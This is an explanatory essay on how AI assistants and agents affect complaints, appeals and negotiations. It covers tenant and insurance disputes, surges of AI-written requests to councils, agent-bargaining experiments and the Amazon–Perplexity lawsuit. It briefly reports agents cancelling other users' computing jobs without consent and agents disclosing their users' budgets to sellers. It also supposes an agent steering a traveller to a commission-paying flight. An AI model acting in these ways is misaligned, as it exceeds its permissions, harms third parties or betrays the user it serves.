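In all three systems, changing the facts of a complaint, for example by adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing its style. Complaints written in styles associated with different groups won money at rates that differed by no more than half a percentage point. If companies adopt systems like these, better writing will matter much less than it did with human readers, and an assistant will help mainly by finding evidence, such as a missing bank statement.

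Individual decisions were less reliable. Two differently worded versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some of the rewrites had accidentally changed a fact, but decisions still differed among those that passed a separate check.

### A rent cut and a parking charge

A London tenant called David was paying about $3,400 a month for a one-bedroom flat when his landlord asked for another £17.92. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how David looked up similar flats on the property site Zoopla, then used AI to check his work and draft the paperwork. A tribunal rejected the increase and cut his existing rent by about $279 a month.

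AI saved David the cost of a lawyer, but a new law had also made the challenge safer. Previously, a tenant who challenged a rent increase risked an even higher rent, and the landlord could legally retaliate afterwards. *Rent regulation is back* (Hutchings, 2025) explains that the Renters' Rights Act changed the rules on rent increases and abolished no-fault evictions from May 1, 2026. David might have won without AI, and he might not have dared to challenge his increase before the law changed, even with AI's help.

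We can't tell from one win how often tenants win. Suppose 1,000 tenants use AI to challenge their rent. A reporter could find someone like David whether 50 of them won or 600 did, and tenants who lose are less likely to tell a newspaper. To estimate the benefit of AI, researchers would need the results of all the challenges, including those by similar tenants who didn't use it.

A win may also be weak evidence of who was right. Rafal Gorfal, of Essex, got a £100 parking charge in August 2023 after a queue and a cash-only machine delayed his payment. He gave ChatGPT the debt collectors' letters and got advice on what to say and where to go. The charge was dropped a few weeks before the hearing, three years after it began, according to TechRadar's *‘I did it all with the help of AI’*.

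There was no ruling, so we don't know whether the charge was valid. A hearing might well have cost the other side more than £100, in which case giving up made sense even if the charge was valid.

### The surge in complaints

Complaints that take little effort to write also create work for the people who answer them. Newport City Council in Wales has described a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). Nearby Rhondda Cynon Taf has noticed more complaints about social services that were probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that complaints to British public bodies have grown in number and length, with no extra money to deal with them, and that some cite irrelevant or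 invented sources.

Complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to the Ukrainian news article *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026). AI may explain some of the increase, but so could worse housing or better publicity for the ombudsman.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources attributed a surge in requests to AI. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In nearly all cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts received submissions of more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the surges, and some of them began before ChatGPT.

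They describe the strain so far as moderate, but it will probably grow if agents start to find, file and follow up claims on their own.

### Which responses shut out sound claims?

In over half of the 84 cases, governments had responded to the surge. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, for example to analyse comments on local plans in the UK. In 14, they made it harder to submit a request. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japan used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation.

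Fees are quick to introduce and they work, but they also deter people with good claims. A refundable fee does this less. Suppose a successful complaint is worth £100 and the fee is £50, refunded if the complainant wins. Someone with an 80% chance of success gains £70 on average by complaining, while someone with a 10% chance loses £35. The fee therefore deters only the weak claim, as long as the person with the strong claim has £50 to spare. Someone behind on rent may not, so the fee would need a waiver that is easy to get.

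Length limits are less of a barrier, because an assistant can easily shorten a complaint. A person writing without help may find it harder to fit a complicated history into two pages. Limiting only the first submission and letting staff ask for more would avoid most of this problem.

Filters that reject AI-written complaints seem much worse. If Shin and colleagues are right, AI users are disproportionately people who do badly without it. A filter would block their sound claims along with weak ones, and could wrongly reject complaints that people wrote entirely themselves. Checking whether the cited sources exist would address the actual problem, which is fabricated citations.

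Schmitz and colleagues warn that barriers such as fees and in-person appointments mostly deter poorer people, those with less digital skill and others who are already vulnerable. They prefer structured forms, digital identity checks, and services that pay people what they are owed without an application. A structured form can have fields for the date, the amount and the evidence, which helps people with and without AI. But major redesigns can take years, while an agency can introduce a fee almost immediately.

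An institution could also use AI to rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before deciding on it. When Priest tried this, it removed 94% of one system's gap by education and 87% of its gap by social class, with almost no loss of sensitivity to the facts. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, and didn't make individual decisions more consistent. An institution would have to test the method on its own system first.

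### How many appeals would it take?

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies N claims worth V each. Patients appeal a share a of them, and a share s of those appeals succeeds. The insurer keeps

N × V × (1 − a × s)

Let V be $1,000 and let half of all appeals succeed.

| Wrongful denials | Share appealed | Amount the insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | $9.95 million |
| 10,000 | 10% | $9.5 million |
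| 20,000 | 10% | $19 million |
| 20,000 | 100% | $10 million |

If AI assistants raise the share of denials that patients appeal from 1% to 10%, ten times as many patients get their money, but the insurer loses only $450,000. If cheap automation then doubles the number of wrongful denials, the insurer keeps $19 million from them. Even if every patient appealed, it would still keep slightly more than it did before either change.

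The example leaves out the cost of handling appeals, which gives the insurer some reason to make fewer mistakes. At $200 per appeal, 2,000 appeals would cost $400,000, so the effect here is small. The example also leaves out the harm to patients who go untreated while they wait.

Better appeals help too. If assistants also raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, the insurer with 20,000 wrongful denials and a 10% appeal rate would keep $18.4 million instead of $19 million. Most of that money would still come from the 90% of patients who never appeal.

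### Penalties and automatic review

An insurer that loses an appeal in this example only has to pay what it already owed. A penalty P for each successful appeal would change that. Wrongly denying a claim stops being profitable on average when

P = V × (1 / (a × s) − 1)

With half of appeals succeeding, the penalty needed on a $1,000 claim depends heavily on how many people appeal.

| Share of wrongful denials appealed | Penalty needed per successful appeal |
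|---|---|
| 1% | $199,000 |
| 10% | $19,000 |
| 50% | $3,000 |
| 100% | $1,000 |

No legislature is likely to impose a $199,000 penalty over a $1,000 claim, but a $3,000 penalty is more plausible. By raising the number of appeals, AI assistants could make a penalty of that size large enough to matter, so assistants and penalties work better together than either does alone.

Penalties have drawbacks, however. An insurer that would lose $4,000 if an appeal succeeded has more reason to hire lawyers to fight it, which could lower the success rate. It might also approve treatments that patients don't need and pass the cost on through higher premiums. A penalty limited to denials that the insurer should have known were wrong would reduce this risk but would be harder to enforce.

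Automatic review would remove the need for patients to appeal. Suppose an independent reviewer checks every denial and catches 80% of the wrongful ones. If the insurer wrongly denies 10,000 claims, it keeps $2 million from the 2,000 denials the reviewer misses. Doubling the wrongful denials would raise that to $4 million, but a $250 penalty for each one caught would eliminate the profit.

Reviewing every denial is expensive because the reviewer also has to check the correct ones. If 90,000 denials were correct and each review costs $40, checking those takes $3.6 million of the $4 million spent to return $8 million to patients. AI could lower the cost. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) suggests using a model to predict which denials should be overturned, so that regulators can review those first and audit past decisions, though it tests the idea only with a rudimentary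 prototype. The reviewer's system would also have to be independent of the insurer's, since two copies of the same model could make the same mistakes.

Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review begins only after a patient or doctor appeals. Extending it to a random sample of all refusals would cost much less than reviewing every one, and would cover some people who never appeal.

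## Who gains when AI agents bargain for both sides?

An AI assistant can help someone write to an institution, but an AI agent can also negotiate for them. If the other side has an agent too, the two agents can agree on a price before anyone on either side has read any of the negotiation.

Suppose a seller will accept at least $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay at most $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have a surplus of $40 to divide. At $80, each gains $20. If a better agent gets the seller $90, the price is only 12.5% higher, but the buyer's gain falls by half.

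### Better agents get better prices

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against all the others, for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

To measure what a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever pairing of agents they examined. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, played both sides, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. A buyer using the much older GPT-3.5 against the same seller got only 3.0% off. Switching to GPT-3.5 raised the buyer's average payment by just 2%, probably because that average depends mostly on the most expensive products. Sellers with a weak agent lost more, as a seller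 using GPT-3.5 against a DeepSeek-R1 buyer received 14% less than a seller using DeepSeek-R1.

The seller's choice of model also mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points against a GPT-3.5 buyer. If the same is true in real shops, shops will gain more from upgrading their agents than customers will. Part of the reason may be that only the seller knows the wholesale cost, which a good agent can use to judge how far to lower the price.

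Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's staff told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent got $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on Slack without asking anyone for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the staff exchanged the goods.

That was one of four versions of the market that Anthropic ran at the same time. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are roughly 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, a buyer paid $65 for a broken folding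 bike when the seller had Opus and $38 for the same bike when the seller had Haiku.

In this market, the buyer's model mattered about as much as the seller's. That may be because everyone was selling their own things to colleagues, and nobody knew the costs as a shop would.

### Would anyone notice a worse deal?

Anthropic's staff rated deals by Opus and Haiku agents as about equally fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

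A buyer who pays $90 for a bicycle worth $100 to them sees a gain of $10, but doesn't see that a better agent would have paid $80. People who can't tell that their agent is worse have little reason to switch, so competition between agent companies may do less than hoped to close the gap.

The staff were trading small things with colleagues, and they might have examined a rent or a salary more closely. They were also volunteers who work for Anthropic, which makes the agents. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive models are worth paying for, although the finding that users can't tell the difference does little to serve that interest.

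### The person behind the agent

Even if everyone had the same agent, some people would use it better. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write instructions for agents negotiating the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a larger bonus for a larger share. Everyone had the same information and could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

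These deals varied at least as much as when people haggled with each other directly, which suggests that agents didn't erase the differences between people. *Agentic Interactions* reports that who wrote the instructions mattered as much as, and often more than, shared information or code. The characteristics the researchers measured, including gender and personality, explained only about 17% of the variation. The paper calls the ability to make an agent pursue one's own goals "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality.

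People also seem to split the difference less often when agents negotiate for them. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, reports in its summary *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* that about 35% of the human deals in the experiment divided the $4,000 evenly, compared with 14% of the agents' deals. Bad negotiators have the most to lose if even splits disappear, because even splits protect them.

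Anthropic's results seem to conflict with this, since instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once the researchers accounted for what people had asked for. But those instructions came from interviews of less than ten minutes, while the Camry negotiators wrote and tested a whole strategy. Tone may matter less than strategy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between agents, in which warmer instructions were associated with better outcomes.

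How patient an agent is told to be does seem to matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The patience agents were told to show accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. This instruction costs nothing, so it could help people who can't afford to wait. A tenant who needs a deposit back this month can have an agent bargain as if there were no hurry. But the landlord's agent can do the same, and the tenant still has to pay the next month's rent on time.

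### Do the gaps persist with newer models?

GPT-3.5 was already old when Zhu and colleagues tested it, and Anthropic has since replaced both models in its experiment. Current agents should make fewer of the worst mistakes. But the two sides compete directly, so the gap between them can persist even if every agent improves.

The more recent *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reports on more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or planned a shared budget. More capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker agents.

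The weaker side may end up no worse off, even with a smaller share, if the stronger agent increases the surplus. Suppose a strong seller's agent raises the surplus on the bicycle from $40 to $50 by offering to deliver it. If the seller takes 60%, the buyer still gets $20, as much as with an even split of $40. If the seller takes 70%, the buyer gets $15, which is $5 less than with the even split.

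Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference in the Camry negotiations, so the advantage of a better model probably varies with the task. For an ordinary buyer, learning to instruct the agent may sometimes help more than paying for a better one.

### Deals that used to be too much trouble

Optimists hope that agents will make bargaining easy enough for ordinary people to do far more of it. Sharp and colleagues cite Séb Krier's argument that agents could make agreements easier to reach and so allow new kinds of social bargaining. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) explores a similar idea. Its title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who showed that bargaining can settle many conflicts if it takes little enough time and money.

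Suppose a bar earns $600 a month from staying open after 11pm, and each of its 200 neighbours would pay $5 a month for quiet. Quiet is worth $1,000 a month to the neighbours, so they could pay the bar $800 a month to close early and everyone would be better off. But if bringing each neighbour into the deal takes $10 of somebody's time, arranging it costs $2,000 and nobody tries. If AI agents can do it for 10 cents per neighbour, arranging the deal costs $20.

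Even when agents make bargaining easy, a neighbour whose agent falsely reports that quiet is worth nothing gets it for free, and if enough neighbours do this the deal collapses. The outcome also depends on people's starting rights, which agents can help them use but don't improve. If the law lets the bar stay open, the neighbours have to pay it to close early, and those who can't spare $5 have no influence. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bar would have to offer them $1,000 to stay open. That's more than it earns, so it closes early and they pay nothing.

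Agents may do more to weaken online platforms' hold over their users. Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent working across many services makes it easier to compare them and to leave. It could also find other people with the same grievance and help them complain or leave together. This would reduce one of the advantages Galanter described, because normally only the institution sees all the cases. A company would find it harder to ignore 50,000 customers whose agents will all move them on the same day than a single customer who threatens to leave over a fee.

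### Prices for one customer

Sellers can use AI to charge each customer a different price, based on their estimate of the most that person would pay. Suppose a product costs a shop $60, and three customers would pay at most $100, $85 and $70. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it profits most by charging $85. It sells two and makes a $50 profit, the first customer pays $15 less than their maximum, and the third doesn't buy. If the shop knows each customer's maximum and charges just under it, it sells all three and makes almost $75. The third customer now gets the product, but the customers together gain almost nothing.

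An agent can hurt the buyer it represents by revealing too much. Zhu and colleagues told the buyers' agents not to disclose their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. The DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models, such as o3, avoided this.

Agents with more money to spend also bargained less hard. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the budgets that produced the largest and smallest discounts. Part of that gap is automatic, because an agent that can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, it seems wise to give an agent a spending limit for each purchase rather than access to a bank balance.

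A good agent can also protect its user by finding a better offer elsewhere. If another shop sells the same product for $70, the first shop can't charge $100, no matter how much it knows about the customer. This works only if the shops compete on price. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without explicit agreement. In such a market, an agent that checks ten shops will find high prices at all of them.

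### When everyone sends an agent

People's interests often conflict with each other's as well as with an institution's. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies what happens when several people's agents need the same limited resource. It compares a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each person has an agent and the agents can message each other. The tests covered 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

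| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers with a shared release deadline | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic | Patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

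In the fourth setting, groups ordered food, reserved restaurants or booked trips, and one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

Agents often finalized the order or booking too early. The person's request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before finalizing in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts, Opus 5 honoured the request 46% of the time with no changes and 73% of the time when agents had to read their messages before checking out.

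Some agents also advanced their own user's interests by harming other people's. When a group shared a computing budget, agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without their consent, while agents based on Opus 5 never did. Everyone in a group had the same model, but in a mixed group, a person whose agent left other people's jobs alone might well lose out to someone whose agent didn't.

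Better rules can solve much of this. In the clinic, the team's success rate rose to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, when the agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call.

Who gains from a single agent also depends on who controls it. A clinic's agent that handles every patient's requests can put the most urgent cases first, but the clinic decides what counts as urgent. Patients may therefore be better off with a shared agent for scheduling and their own agents for disputing bills, because in a dispute the clinic is their opponent.

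### Whom does the agent serve?

An agent can improve a person's bargaining position only if it works for that person. But the company that supplies the agent may also earn money from the businesses the agent deals with.

Suppose an agent's maker earns no commission on a $300 flight but 10% on a similar $320 flight. If the agent books the second flight, the traveller pays $20 more and the maker earns $32. Advertising could have the same effect if sellers pay for a place on the agent's shortlist. A shop's own agent might give honest advice about everything the shop sells but never mention that a rival is cheaper.

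Users may not notice this, since Anthropic's staff didn't notice price differences of about 12%. The problem could be worst for people with little money, who are more likely to use an agent that costs them nothing and whose provider makes money in other ways, such as commissions. A subscription reduces the need for commissions but doesn't rule them out.

Pattison and colleagues draw on work by Sayash Kapoor and others, who argue for "agent advocates" that answer to users rather than platforms. People often have choices online that they lack the time or information to use, and a loyal agent could turn those choices into leverage. Laws could support this by banning commissions or requiring companies to disclose them. Regulators could also test an agent by sending it the same request many times, varying only which seller pays a commission, and checking whether its recommendation changes.

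Even a loyal agent can misunderstand what its user wants, because nobody can write instructions for every situation. Imas and colleagues call this "specification hazard". In Anthropic's market, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Can a website shut out a customer's agent?

A loyal agent is of little use if websites can block it. The most important case so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon had told the company that its AI products weren't authorized to use the store. Perplexity then declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

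Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court issued an injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court reasoned the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed. The standard that Pattison and colleagues thought was forming comes from this ruling.

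On August 4, a federal appeals court overturned the injunction. It found that Amazon would probably lose on the hacking claims because it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's interpretation. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

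Perplexity's assistant can therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the case continues in the lower court. But Retail Insight Network notes that the appeals court limited its decision to the evidence so far and set no general rule for AI agents. The ruling is about hacking laws and doesn't require Amazon to accept agents, so Amazon can still try to detect and block them. Other websites may have more success with claims based on their terms of service.

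Amazon has some reasonable concerns, such as customers' privacy. It also argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. That filtering is a real burden, but Amazon also sells advertising, which gives it a reason to dislike shoppers who never look at the ads.

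Pattison and colleagues propose that agents should identify themselves and say whom they act for, and that platforms should disclose how they treat agents. Identification would help a shop tell a customer's agent from a fraudulent bot, but it would also make the agent easier to block. The proposal therefore helps customers only if the law limits when a shop may turn their agents away.
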